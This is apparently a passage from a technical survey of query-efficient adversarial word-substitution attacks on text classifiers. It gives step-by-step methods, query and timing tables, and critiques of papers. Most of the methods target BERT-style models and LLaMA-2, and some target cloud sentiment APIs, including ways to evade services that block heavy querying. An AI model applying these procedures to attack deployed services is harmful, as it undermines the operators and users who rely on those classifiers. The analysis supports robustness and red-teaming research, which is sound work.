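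The comparison with A2T is also between attacks that need different access to the victim model. Singh and colleagues describe the competing attacks as black-box, but A2T ranks words by gradient, so it needs the model's parameters. Its count of 14 to 18 queries per review leaves out the gradient computation. An attacker who sees only class probabilities could use BAE or GAversary but not A2T as it stands.

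BAE and A2T also reject replacements with the wrong part of speech and texts that drift too far from the original, while GAversary has neither constraint. Constraints take time to check and, as Zhan and colleagues found, lower the success rate, so GAversary could owe much of its strength and speed to leaving them out rather than to its genetic search. Running all three attacks with the same constraints would separate the two explanations. Average sentence similarity is only slightly lower for GAversary (0.84 on BERT, against 0.85 for BAE and 0.87 for A2T), but Chiang and Lee showed that this measure barely drops for some bad replacements.

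GAversary shouldn't change stop words according to its own description, but Singh and colleagues report that it replaced "the" with "per" several times.

The reported settings are also inconsistent. The text of the paper gives a population of 60 and says the results stopped improving after 20 generations, while the table of settings lists a population of 20 and a limit of 30 generations. The query counts fit the smaller population better. The attack queries the victim model to compare the candidates for each mutation, and with 60 texts and five mutations each, the first generation takes 300 mutations. But the average review took only 89 to 133 queries. Even a population of 20 needs 100 mutations, so many must have had very few candidates or produced texts that the attack had already tested. Anyone who reruns GAversary with a population of 60 may get quite different running times.

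### When the victim model is a large language model

The number of queries affects running time most when each query is slow. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how long each part of BERT-Attack takes. When the victim model was BERT, the parts took similar amounts of time. When it was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 language model trained to classify reviews, more than 80% of the time went on ranking the words and testing replacements, the two steps that query the victim model.

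TF-Attack avoids most of the waiting for the victim model's answers. It asks ChatGPT to sort the words into five levels of importance. This one request replaces the ranking queries, which take one pass through the victim model per word. Words in the same level have no order, so TF-Attack can replace several of them at once and test the result, whereas BERT-Attack replaces one word and waits for the answer before moving on to the next. TF-Attack also tries more candidates for words in the higher levels than for words in the lower ones.

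These are the average seconds per IMDB review. SDM-Attack is an attack that learns the order of replacement by reinforcement learning.

| Attack | LLaMA-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1,034 | 32 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,126 | 29 |
| SDM-Attack | 983 | 21 |
| TF-Attack | 123 | 14 |

TF-Attack is eight to nine times as fast as its rivals on LLaMA-2 but only 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast on BERT, where queries take up a smaller share of the running time. Li, Chen and colleagues claim speed-ups of up to 20 times, which may hold for the longest reviews, since BERT-Attack's running time rises steeply with length while TF-Attack's stays fairly flat.

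They also tested which part of the attack makes it fast. When they gave BERT-Attack the ChatGPT levels and changed nothing else, its time fell from 11.1 to 3.3 (they don't give the unit). Its success rate rose from 84.2% to 86.9% and its modification rate fell from 9.9% to 9.2%, so it improved on all three measures. The full TF-Attack was only a little faster, at 2.7, with a success rate of 87.7% and a modification rate of 9.9%.

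Replacing words in random order raised BERT-Attack's running time to 27.6 and lowered its success rate to 75.3%, with 18.4% of the words changed. This seems to conflict with the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, where random order used far fewer queries than deletion ranking on long reviews. The number of candidates probably explains the difference. Strict constraints in the benchmark left very few replacements per word, so trying an unimportant word took only slightly more queries than ranking it. BERT-Attack has up to 48 candidates per word, so each unimportant word can waste dozens of queries, while ranking a word takes only one.

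TF-Attack isn't purely word-level, because it also adds typos, extra punctuation and meaningless user names such as "@kjdjq2" to help its texts fool other models. Its 87.7% success rate includes these changes. A version without them succeeded on 86.7% of the reviews and changed 7.4% of the words, which is still a higher success rate and a smaller edit than any of the three rivals achieved against LLaMA-2. This version would dominate all three if it also ran in about 123 seconds, but the timings aren't reported separately for each version.

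### SEP-Attack: ten queries, but minutes of computation

An attacker can also move the search away from the victim model. SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, does this with four surrogate models and at most ten queries per text. Against BERT it succeeded on 58.8% of news items and 93.0% of Yelp reviews. (One of the paper's tables gives 99.1% for Yelp, but this matches the IMDB result and is probably a copying error.)

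The attacker doesn't know which surrogates behave most like the victim model, so the attack uses four different sets of weights for combining them. For each set, it repeats these steps ten times:

1. Delete each word in turn to estimate its importance to the surrogates, then draw an order in which to replace the words.
2. Replace words in that order, each with the synonym that most lowers the surrogates' combined confidence in the correct label, until 20% of the words have changed.
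3. Restore original words one at a time, each time choosing the restoration that leaves the confidence lowest, until less than 15% of the words differ from the original.

This gives up to 40 candidate texts. The attack then checks how well slightly altered versions of each candidate fool the surrogates, and it submits the best ten. The idea is that a text is less likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogates if its altered versions also fool them.

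The third step shows why long texts take so much time. A 152-word review, about the average for Yelp, has 31 changed words after the second step and must get down to 22. The attack tests 31 restorations, then 30, down to 23, or 243 tests in all. With four surrogates and 40 repetitions, this takes about 39,000 passes, unless the program stores and reuses earlier answers. A 43-word news item goes from nine changed words to six, which takes 24 tests, or about 3,800 passes. The Yelp review is 3.5 times as long but needs about ten times as many passes for this step, and each pass takes longer. This fits the measured times of 20.6 seconds for news and 245.4 for Yelp, which differ by a factor of about 12.

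The 20% limit in the second step is adjustable, and Liu and colleagues timed the attack at three settings while keeping the final limit at 15%.

| Temporary limit on changed words | News: success | News: seconds | Yelp: success | Yelp: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 50.2% | 16 | 86.7% | 207 |
| 20% | 58.8% | 20.6 | 93.0% | 245.4 |
| 22.5% | 59.6% | 30 | 94.2% | 289 |

A looser temporary limit lets the attack try more words before it decides which changes to keep. This raises both its success rate and its running time without allowing larger final edits. Loosening the limit by one step is worthwhile on news items, where it adds 4.6 seconds and raises the success rate by 8.6 percentage points. The second step adds 9.4 seconds and gains 0.8 points, or about four texts in 500. On Yelp, the first step takes about 6 seconds per point gained and the second about 36.

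Liu and colleagues don't say whether their running times are per text or for the whole set, but they are almost certainly per text. If 20.6 seconds were the total for all 500 news items, each would have taken about 40 milliseconds, far too little time for thousands of passes through four models. At 245 seconds each, the 500 Yelp reviews take about 34 hours on the study's A800 graphics cards.

They also give no times for the rival attacks, but we can work out how slow the victim model must be for SEP-Attack to be faster than one of the six rivals that search by querying the model. If the rival uses its whole budget of 100 queries per text, 90 more than SEP-Attack, and does no other work, SEP-Attack is faster when a query takes more than 0.23 seconds on news items or 2.7 seconds on Yelp reviews. At one second per query, as in *Learning to Attack*, SEP-Attack would therefore be faster on news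 items but slower on Yelp reviews. It would still succeed more often, and making fewer queries would also help against a service that charges per query or blocks users who send too many.

### Other computation that saves queries

Some attacks do a lot of local computation to decide whether to query the victim model with a text. The label-only attack LBA, by Guo and colleagues, scores each proposed edit with the Universal Sentence Encoder for similarity, the language model GPT-2 for perplexity and the program LanguageTool for grammatical errors. It then rejects some edits before querying the victim model. A rejected edit takes three checks and no queries, so the query budgets in Guo and colleagues' experiments don't limit the total computation.

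The Bayesian attack in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* repeatedly refits a statistical model. The fitting time grows with the cube of the number of texts in the model, so doubling the texts makes fitting take eight times as long. To limit this, the attack works on one block of words at a time and fits the model only to a varied sample of the earlier texts for that block. The fitting time then stops growing with the total number of queries. On the two Yelp reviews timed in the paper, of 40 and 641 words, these shortcuts greatly reduced the running time once the number of queries became large.

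With the shortcuts, the attack found successful texts sooner than PWWS on Yelp reviews when the victim model was XLNet-large, a transformer big enough that each avoided query saves a lot of time. The result may not hold for a small victim model such as WordCNN, where the fitting could take longer than the queries it replaces.

*SoK* (2023) compares two attacks on image classifiers, a Bayesian attack and RayS, which does little local computation. Both use only the predicted label. The Bayesian attack succeeds more often when both are limited to a few queries, but RayS succeeds much more often when both have the same local running time.

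### Why seconds from different papers don't compare

Three of the papers above timed TextFooler on IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim model. It took 17.3 seconds per review in the A2T experiment, 32 in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment and 42.4 in Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack experiment. These times may differ because of hardware, batch sizes or TextFooler's thresholds, and the variation is large enough to hide differences between attacks. A2T took 6.0 seconds and BERT-Attack took 16.0, but TextFooler's times suggest that the machine or settings in the BERT-Attack experiment were more than twice as slow.

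The order of the attacks by speed can also change. TextFooler took 2.65 times as long as BERT-Attack in Li and colleagues' experiment, but in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment it took only 10% longer on BERT and slightly less time on LLaMA-2.

Papers that aim to save queries don't always show whether their attacks also save time. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* gives a running time of roughly 30 minutes for each combination of attack parts, or about 1.8 seconds per text with 1,000 texts per run. Because it gives the same rounded figure for every combination, readers can't tell whether those with fewer queries finished sooner.

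## How far can queries be cut before an attack gets weaker?

An attacker can cut some queries with almost no drop in success rate, but the size of the saving depends on the attack used for comparison. In the most recent experiments, from September 2025, one version of the Hybrid Select method was tested on long movie reviews. Averaged over six victim models, it used 23% fewer queries than an earlier query-saving method, but only 8% fewer than ordinary word importance ranking.

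All the attacks below have access to the target model's class probabilities. Most are based on TextFooler or PWWS and are designed to use fewer queries without lowering the success rate.

### Where the queries go

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) reports query counts for TextFooler against BERT. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words, and the rest to test replacements.

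| Dataset | Words per text | Queries per text | Share spent on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 19% |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 18% |
| News items | 43 | 357 | 12% |

Removing the queries that rank words would cut TextFooler's total by less than a fifth, because most of its queries test replacements, up to 50 per word. With WordNet, which offers far fewer replacements, the attack in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* used 425 queries per IMDB review against DistilBERT, about half of them for ranking words.

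Ranking words with fewer queries usually gives a worse ranking, so the attack uses some of the saved queries on words that hardly matter and ends up changing more words.

### Ranking the words with another model

*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the victim model. It trains a "selector" network on reviews from another source, for example Yelp reviews when the victim model classifies IMDB reviews. The selector learns to pick the few words from which a second network can best predict the label, and its scores determine the ranking. The replacement step is the same as TextFooler's.

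Against BERT on IMDB, using learned scores instead of querying the model to rank words cut the average number of queries by 11%, from 981 to 874, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 12%. Skipping the ranking should have saved about 215 queries, but roughly half of that saving was lost because the attack changed 22 words per review instead of 18.7, and each changed word takes about 40 queries. On short movie reviews it saved nothing, using 184 queries against TextFooler's 182. A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), also uses learned scores, on the grounds that the number of queries they need doesn't grow with the number of words.

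Liu and colleagues go much further with SEP-Attack, which needs at most ten queries per text.

### Grouping similar replacements

PWWS tests every replacement for every word to rank the words. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, test only a sample of the replacements. They score each word as follows:

1. Replace the word with each of its synonyms and drop the texts that break the constraints.
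2. Turn each remaining text into a list of numbers with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
3. Draw five random directions and record which side of each one the text falls on. This gives every text a five-bit code, and texts with the same code go into the same bucket.
4. Repeat step 3 fifteen times and keep the round with the fewest buckets.
5. Query the victim model with one random text from each bucket, and record the largest fall in confidence.
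6. Multiply this fall by the word's weight in an attention model, a network that learns how much each word contributes to a prediction. Maheshwary and colleagues train it on a different dataset from the victim model's.

Step 3 uses locality-sensitive hashing. Two texts whose vectors are at an angle $\theta$ fall on the same side of a random hyperplane with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. If their cosine similarity is 0.96, the angle is about 16 degrees, and they get the same five-bit code about 62% of the time. If ten synonyms fall into three buckets, the attack needs three queries for the word instead of ten.

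The attack then replaces words in order, testing every synonym of each. These results are against BERT, with each rival's own replacement words. In MNLI's sentence pairs, the attack changes only the first sentence.

| Rival | Dataset | Queries: rival / hashing | Success: rival / hashing | Words changed: rival / hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | IMDB | 1,584 / 563 | 97.5% / 96.4% | 5.2% / 7.5% |
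| PWWS | Yelp | 1,014 / 366 | 93.8% / 92.6% | 7.3% / 9.9% |
| PWWS | MNLI | 190 / 66 | 96.8% / 95.1% | 7.1% / 9.6% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 1,130 / 750 | 98.8% / 98.4% | 9.0% / 6.9% |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 810 / 546 | 94.6% / 93.2% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| TextFooler | MNLI | 113 / 100 | 85.9% / 86.2% | 11.6% / 11.4% |

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their hashing attack uses at least 65% fewer queries than PWWS and 33% fewer than TextFooler, with a loss of less than 2% in success. Their success figures are accurate, but the query savings vary more than this suggests. Across BERT and an LSTM, they range from 62% to 74% against PWWS and from 12% to 39% against TextFooler. The savings against TextFooler are smaller because it ranks words with one query each, and the hashing attack also needs at least one query for every word that has a permitted replacement.

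Against BERT, the share of words changed was also about 2.5 percentage points higher than with PWWS, so some of the query savings came with larger edits. Cutting queries further quickly weakens the attack. When Maheshwary and colleagues dropped both the hashing and the attention model and took the words in random order, the IMDB attack used 508 queries instead of 563, but its success rate fell from 96.4% to 90.5% and the share of changed words rose from 7.5% to 13.3%.

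In this case, using fewer queries also made the attack faster, despite the extra encoding. Attacking 500 Yelp reviews took one hour, compared with two and a half hours for TextFooler and three for PWWS.

### Reusing the answers to earlier queries

An attacker with many texts to attack can learn from the earlier ones. Li and Yang fit a logistic regression to all the queries so far, predicting from the words in a query whether it flipped the label. Words with large coefficients are most often linked to success, so the attack tries them first in the next text and skips the queries that would rank its words.

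One attack saves queries within each text by using one substitution to narrow the candidates for the next. If replacing "wonderful" with "wondrous" lowers the model's confidence most, the attack records the direction from "wonderful" to "wondrous" in the embedding. For the next word, it collects 100 neighbours but tests only the 30 that lie closest to that direction.

| Dataset | Queries: TextFooler / with reuse | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
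|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1,134 / 404 | 13.6% / 13.4% | 6.1% / 6.1% |
| Yelp | 827 / 471 | 6.6% / 2.7% | 13.9% / 13.7% |
| News items | 357 / 188 | 12.5% / 12.2% | 22.0% / 26.6% |

This cuts queries by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 with no loss of strength, although the edits to news items grew. On IMDB, the new ranking alone saved 704 queries, over three times as many as TextFooler uses for ranking. It probably also led the attack to waste fewer queries on words whose replacements have no effect.

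Li and Yang's summary reports a 3- to 30-fold reduction in queries, but the upper figure comes from the genetic attack, where the average on IMDB fell from 6,493 queries to 212 and accuracy under attack fell from 45.7% to 13.6%. These changes can't be attributed to reuse alone, because the baseline is the BERT-Attack paper's figure from only 50 reviews, and Li and Yang's version has a population of about 5 instead of 60. Their version also changed more words, 7.6% instead of 4.9%.

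*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps TextFooler's ranking and reuses past results only for replacements. It records in a table how much each replacement for each word has lowered the model's confidence. When a word turns up again, the attack uses a statistical test to find the replacements that have done better than the one at the top-30% mark, and queries the model only with those.

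BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average in attacks on WordCNN, an LSTM and BERT, each trained on three sets of reviews. Accuracy under attack was at most 1.3 percentage points higher than with TextFooler. BufferSearch changed a larger share of words in all nine experiments, by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

Both methods suit an attacker with many texts, because someone who wants to change the label of a single text has no history to use.

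### Searching groups of words

Greedy search needs far more queries than word importance ranking, so there is more room to cut them. In *PARSE*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) try to match greedy search's success rate with fewer queries. They argue that ranking fails because the order of the words is unstable. When they deleted the least important word from a text and ranked the rest again, 45.5% of the words in short movie reviews and 72.4% of those in Yelp reviews changed position, mostly by swapping with words of similar importance.

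PARSE groups each run of neighbouring unstable words in the ranking and changes the words in a group together. It works through the groups in order of importance and keeps several partial edits, as beam search does. Here are the results for an LSTM on short movie reviews with HowNet replacements.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Queries per text | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by unknown-word token | 72.5% | 52 | 9.95% |
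| PARSE, beam width 1 | 74.2% | 73 | 9.52% |
| PARSE, beam width 8 | 80.4% | 159 | 9.76% |
| Greedy search | 81.7% | 253 | 8.79% |

With a beam width of 1, PARSE uses 21 more queries than ranking, about as many as it takes to rank the words a second time. With a beam width of 8, it uses 37% fewer queries than greedy search, but its success rate is 1.3 points lower and its edits are slightly larger. More of the gain over ranking comes from the beam than from the groups, since a version with the same beam but no groups reached 77.2% success.

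The saving is larger on long texts. Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, also with HowNet, greedy search succeeded on 96.4% of texts with 3,327 queries, while PARSE succeeded on 96.8% with 1,065 queries. Ranking reached 91.8% with 221 queries, so PARSE saves queries only for an attacker who would otherwise use a more thorough search than ranking.

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues describe PARSE as choosing the best combination of replacements for a whole group. Unstable groups in Yelp reviews average 9 to 13 words, and nine words with two options each have 512 combinations. The query counts are too low for the program to test every combination, so it presumably tests only some of them.

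### Halving the text

BinarySelect, from Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, makes the ranking itself cheaper by deleting many words at once. For a text of 256 words, it works like this:

1. Delete the first 128 words and query the model, then put them back, delete the last 128 and query again.
2. Keep the half whose deletion lowered the probability of the correct label more.
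3. Split that half into two parts of 64 words, and test the effect of deleting each part from the full text.
4. Continue with parts of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 word.

In a text of 256 words, finding the first word this way takes eight splits with two queries each, or 16 queries, while ranking takes 256. In general, finding the first word takes $2 \log_2 n$ queries in a text of $n$ words.

The attack stores all these scores, so to find a second word it goes back to the most promising part that it hasn't yet split. If this is the other half of the text, the search takes another seven splits, or 14 queries. If it is the word next to the first one, the search takes no more queries because that word already has a score. The table gives the maximum number of queries that halving can need for a 256-word text.

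| Influential words found | Queries, at most | Queries for a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 | 30 | 256 |
| 8 | 94 | 256 |
| 16 | 158 | 256 |
| 32 | 254 | 256 |
| 256 | 510 | 256 |

An ordinary ranking may work better for an attack that has to examine more than about an eighth of the words. On IMDB reviews, halving took 57 queries on average to find ten words, while ranking took 231. On news items, halving took 36 queries and ranking took 40.

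Halving can also miss important words. Suppose the first half of a positive review contains "superb" and several complaints. Deleting that half removes the complaints along with "superb", so the model's confidence may hardly fall, and the attack searches the other half instead. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the first ten words that halving found didn't include the word that ranking put first.

Ghosh and Rusert tested both methods with WordNet synonyms and different limits on the number of changed words. These are the results for BERT on IMDB, with success rates calculated from their accuracy figures.

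| Most words the attack may change | Queries: ranking / halving | Success: ranking / halving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 265 / 82 | 21.9% / 10.8% |
| 15 | 317 / 173 | 44.4% / 28.5% |
| 30 | 373 / 268 | 60.7% / 45.1% |
| 50 | 425 / 361 | 74.6% / 61.5% |
| no limit | 578 / 746 | 96.1% / 95.1% |

At a limit of 15 words, halving saves 45% of the queries but loses over a third of the successes. With no limit, it succeeds about as often as ranking and needs 29% more queries. (Ghosh and Rusert weigh the two changes in a single score, the Effectiveness Differential Ratio.)

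Halving looks better when the two methods have different limits on changed words. With a limit of 30, halving succeeded on 45.1% of reviews with 268 queries, while ranking with a limit of 15 succeeded on 44.4% with 317. An attacker who accepts more changed words can therefore use halving to get a similar success rate with about 15% fewer queries. Ghosh and Rusert don't report modification rates, so it is unknown how many more words halving actually changed.

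At a limit of 15 words, the results were better on Yelp, where halving cut queries by 32% and success against BERT fell from 52.6% to 47.1%. Halving did not reduce the number of queries on news items.

### Hybrid Select and Dynamic Select

Ghosh and Rusert also estimated how many queries an attacker could avoid by knowing in advance how many words must change in each review. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, using halving for reviews that needed 30 changes or fewer and ranking for the others took 341 queries, compared with 407 for ranking alone and 526 for halving alone. A real attacker doesn't know how many changes a review needs, and the model's confidence in the original text predicted it poorly.

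The 2025 methods combine halving and ranking without this knowledge. Hybrid Select splits the text into two, three or six parts, keeps the part whose deletion does the most damage, and splits it again. When the part has shrunk to 10% of the original text, the attack ranks the words inside it one by one. In a 256-word text split in two each time, four splits take 8 queries and leave 16 words, which take another 16 queries. The total is 24 queries, compared with 16 for pure halving, but the attack measures the separate effects of 16 words instead of two.

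The sentence-level version first deletes each sentence in turn to avoid cutting sentences in half. Dynamic Select uses a separate set of texts to find which number of parts needs the fewest queries at each text length.

The experiments used WordNet synonyms to attack 1,000 texts from each dataset, with no limit on the number of words changed. The victim models included DistilBERT, DeBERTa (a successor to BERT) and four other language models. The table compares ordinary ranking on IMDB with the sentence-level version, which uses three parts for later splits. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

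| Victim model | Queries: ranking / sentence-level | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 / 362 | 99% / 98% | 7% / 9% |
| DeBERTa | 303 / 302 | 70% / 71% | 7% / 8% |
| GPT-2 | 593 / 443 | 90% / 98% | 12% / 11% |
| GPT-Neo | 462 / 445 | 98% / 98% | 8% / 11% |
| T5 | 412 / 368 | 99% / 98% | 8% / 11% |
| Llama 3 | 430 / 454 | 98% / 97% | 7% / 10% |

The method used 362 queries where ordinary ranking used 425, a saving of 15%. The paper's summary gives a saving of up to 25.82%, but its example compares the method with halving, which used 484 queries. On Llama 3, where each query takes longest, the method used more queries than ranking and changed more words.

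The result for GPT-2 is hard to explain. With no limit on changed words, ranking eventually tries every word too, so it shouldn't succeed 8 points less often.

Dynamic Select did worse, using more queries than ranking on five of the six victim models on IMDB. The paper recommends the version of Hybrid Select that always splits into three parts overall, but on Yelp this version used more queries than ranking on four of five victim models. On news items it used 2% to 12% fewer queries, but its success rate was one point lower on each model.

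These methods use far fewer queries than PWWS but make larger edits. On IMDB, PWWS used 1,498 queries against DistilBERT and changed 5% of the words, while the sentence-level version used 362 queries and changed 9%.

### Do the savings grow with text length?

If an attack needs to change only a few words however long the text is, searching by halving saves many more queries in longer texts. Finding one word takes 16 queries instead of 256 in a 256-word text, and 20 instead of 1,024 in a 1,024-word text.

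But longer texts usually need more changes. If the attack has to find one word in every 16, halving takes up to 158 queries for a 256-word text and 638 for a 1,024-word text, about 62% of the number ranking needs in both cases. The percentage saved therefore stops growing as texts get longer, although the number of queries saved still rises.

This may be why the 2025 results show no clear effect of text length. On one-sentence movie reviews, Hybrid Select with three parts used 10 to 12 fewer queries, a reduction of 17% to 25%. On IMDB reviews, which are ten times as long, the reduction ranged from one query on DeBERTa to 118 on GPT-2.

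Methods that use fewer queries to test replacements can have a smaller advantage on longer texts. BufferSearch used 40% to 47% fewer queries than TextFooler on short movie reviews, but 22% to 28% fewer on the longer IMDB reviews. It still ranks every word, and ranking takes a larger share of the queries on long reviews.

### What fewer queries buy under a budget

An attack that uses queries more efficiently can flip more texts when few queries are allowed. With a limit of 1,000 queries per text, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack flipped at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best rival. Lv and colleagues found that BufferSearch flipped several times as many texts as TextFooler and PWWS at the lowest query limits, but that the gap closed as the limit rose.

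An attack by Berger and colleagues samples edits at random. Against BERT on IMDB, it used 125 queries per review, fewer than it takes to rank the words once, while BufferSearch used 502. The random attack succeeded on about 31% of the reviews and changed 10.7% of the words, while BufferSearch succeeded on 87% and changed 4.2%.

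## What changes when the attacker sees only the predicted label?

Every attack in the last section uses the victim model's probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words the same way, because deleting one word rarely changes the label. SEP-Attack ranks words using surrogate models instead, but the attacks below rely on the victim model's labels.

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gets some information from labels by submitting parts of a text. For a positive review, the attack first gets the label of each sentence. It then takes the sentences labeled negative and adds positive ones until the combined label turns positive. The attack first changes words in any sentence that can do this alone. This lowered the accuracy of three models on movie reviews by more than 50 percentage points. However, the number of sentence combinations can double with each extra sentence, and a one-sentence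 text has no parts to compare.

### Flipping the label first and repairing the text afterwards

Most label-only attacks skip the ranking. They follow a procedure from Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*:

1. Pick 30% of the word positions at random and replace the words there one at a time with random synonyms, until the label flips.
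2. Put each original word back by itself and note which of these texts keep the wrong label. Then restore those words one after another, starting with the one that helps sentence similarity most, and stop when the next restoration would bring back the correct label.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to find better synonyms for the words that are still changed.

The genetic algorithm maximises similarity to the original text, which the attacker can compute without the victim model. The attacker queries the model only to check that the label is still wrong.

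Suppose the label of a 20-word review flips after the sixth random replacement, which takes six queries. The attack then tests putting back each of the six words by itself, which takes another six. The label stays wrong for four of them, so the attack restores those four one after another, keeping the earlier restorations in place. The label stays wrong after the first two, but the third brings back the correct label, so the attack undoes it and stops. It has used 15 queries and changed four words, or 20% of the review. Improving those four replacements can take up to about 5,100 more queries, because each mutation tests the original word and up to 50 synonyms, and the attack can mutate each word 25 times.

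With no limit on queries, the label-only attack cut BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews to 7.4%, compared with 11.5% under TextFooler, which uses the model's predicted probabilities. The label-only attack also changed fewer words, 10.7% instead of 16.7%. TextFooler never undoes a change, which probably explains much of the gap in edit size.

The first step largely determines whether the attack succeeds. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured edit size with parts of the attack switched off. The accuracy of the victim model, WordCNN, under attack was the same at every stage.

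| Stage | Short movie reviews | News items | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| After random replacement | 39.2% of words changed | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| After restoring original words, with random synonyms for the rest | 11.7% | 11.3% | 3.9% |
| Full attack | 11.2% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Restoring the original words does most of the work. The search for better synonyms mainly helps on news items.

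### From the genetic attack to HQA-Attack

Later attacks kept the first step but were designed to use fewer queries for the rest. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, replaced the genetic algorithm with estimated gradients. TextHoaxer represents all the word changes as a matrix in the embedding space and adjusts it to increase similarity and reduce the number of changes. LeapAttack estimates the gradient from random samples and converts between words and vectors as it goes. Both methods waste queries when their gradient estimates are poor.

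*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returned to word importance. The label gives little information about the original text, but once the text is misclassified, a single change often restores the correct label. TextHacker records which changes do this and leaves those words alone while it repairs the others. With 2,000 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 63.2% of news items and changed 11.9% of the words. Particle swarm, with the same budget and access to probabilities, succeeded on 45.8% and changed 12.1%.

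*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does not use gradients. For each changed word, it tests five random synonyms and keeps the best one that preserves the wrong label as an anchor. It then tests only synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word, starting with those most similar to the original.

HQA-Attack also starts from five random synonyms, but it uses sentence similarity, which it can calculate without queries, to choose which direction of the embedding space to search next. It also recomputes the order of restoration after every restored word. This second change helps a little by itself, as the share of words changed in news items fell from 12.8% to 12.0% when Liu and colleagues added it to LeapAttack.

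These are the results against BERT with 1,000 queries per text.

| Attack | Short movie reviews: words changed | News items: words changed | IMDB: words changed | News items: sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.6% | 0.61 |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% | 15.8% | 5.2% | 0.63 |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 0.63 |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% | 11.0% | 3.6% | 0.74 |

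The comparison leaves out the earlier SSPAttack, although several of the same researchers wrote both papers. In its own paper, SSPAttack changed 10.6%, 10.1% and 2.5% of the words on the three datasets, less than HQA-Attack on each. The two papers' results may not be comparable, because the genetic attack also did much better in the SSPAttack paper (13.3% on news items). Still, there is no good evidence that HQA-Attack makes smaller edits than SSPAttack.

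Both attacks also worked on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. With 350 queries per review, HQA-Attack raised sentence similarity by 5 to 6 points over the best competing attack but changed almost the same share of words (7.12% and 7.18% on Google).

### What the query budget buys

Extra queries mostly make more attacks succeed when the attacker sees probabilities, but mostly make the edits smaller when the attacker sees only the predicted label. Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of attack, with the following results for BERT on news items.

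| Attack | Access | 100 queries: success / words changed | 200 queries | 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | probabilities | 16.1% / 6.3% | 36.2% / 10.2% | 55.9% / 14.4% |
| LeapAttack | label only | 78.0% / 31.8% | 86.0% / 18.9% | 87.7% / 15.8% |

As the budget grows, TextFooler's edits get larger because it starts to succeed on harder texts, which need more changes. LeapAttack's success rate rises by only 10 points, and its edits shrink by half.

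LeapAttack's first step accepts very large edits, whereas TextFooler rejects replacements that lower sentence similarity too far. At 100 queries, LeapAttack's average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for TextFooler. LeapAttack's much higher success rate therefore doesn't show that labels are more useful than probabilities.

The success rate of a label-only attack therefore depends heavily on how large an edit the experimenters accept. Three papers tested LeapAttack against BERT on short movie reviews with 100 queries per text. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6%, with 17.0% of the words changed. *PivotAttack* reports 37.6%, with 5.0% changed, and *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports 26.5%, with 5.4% changed. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, and *PivotAttack* probably uses a similar limit.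 Under such a limit, the random first step is no longer enough for success, because the attack needs further queries to get the edit below 10%.

### Starting from the original text

Like TextFooler, LimeAttack and PivotAttack look for important words in the original text and change those first, rather than starting from a heavily altered text.

LimeAttack estimates each word's importance by masking several words at once, because this flips the label more often than deleting one. It collects labels for about as many masked copies as the text has words, then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the words that remain. Each word's coefficient is its importance, and a beam search of width 10 replaces words in order of importance. Without probabilities to compare the candidates, the search keeps a mixture of the most similar texts, the least similar texts and random ones. In a test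 on short movie reviews, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of texts with this mixture, compared with 35.8% when it kept only the most similar.

With 100 queries per text, LimeAttack's success rate against BERT was 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than that of the best label-only rival on four datasets. Ranking the words takes many queries when the text is long. Yahoo questions average 151 words, so masking each word in turn would use up all 100 queries, and the attack presumably makes fewer masked copies there.

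PivotAttack, from March 2026, criticises LimeAttack for scoring each word separately. It looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the label in place. For a set $S$, it estimates

$$p_S = P(\text{label stays the same} \mid \text{words in } S \text{ stay, others change at random})$$

and tries to find the smallest set with $p_S$ of at least 0.85. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" isn't quite enough to hold the label, but keeping "great" and "character" is. The attack then replaces those two words with synonyms from the counter-fitted embedding.

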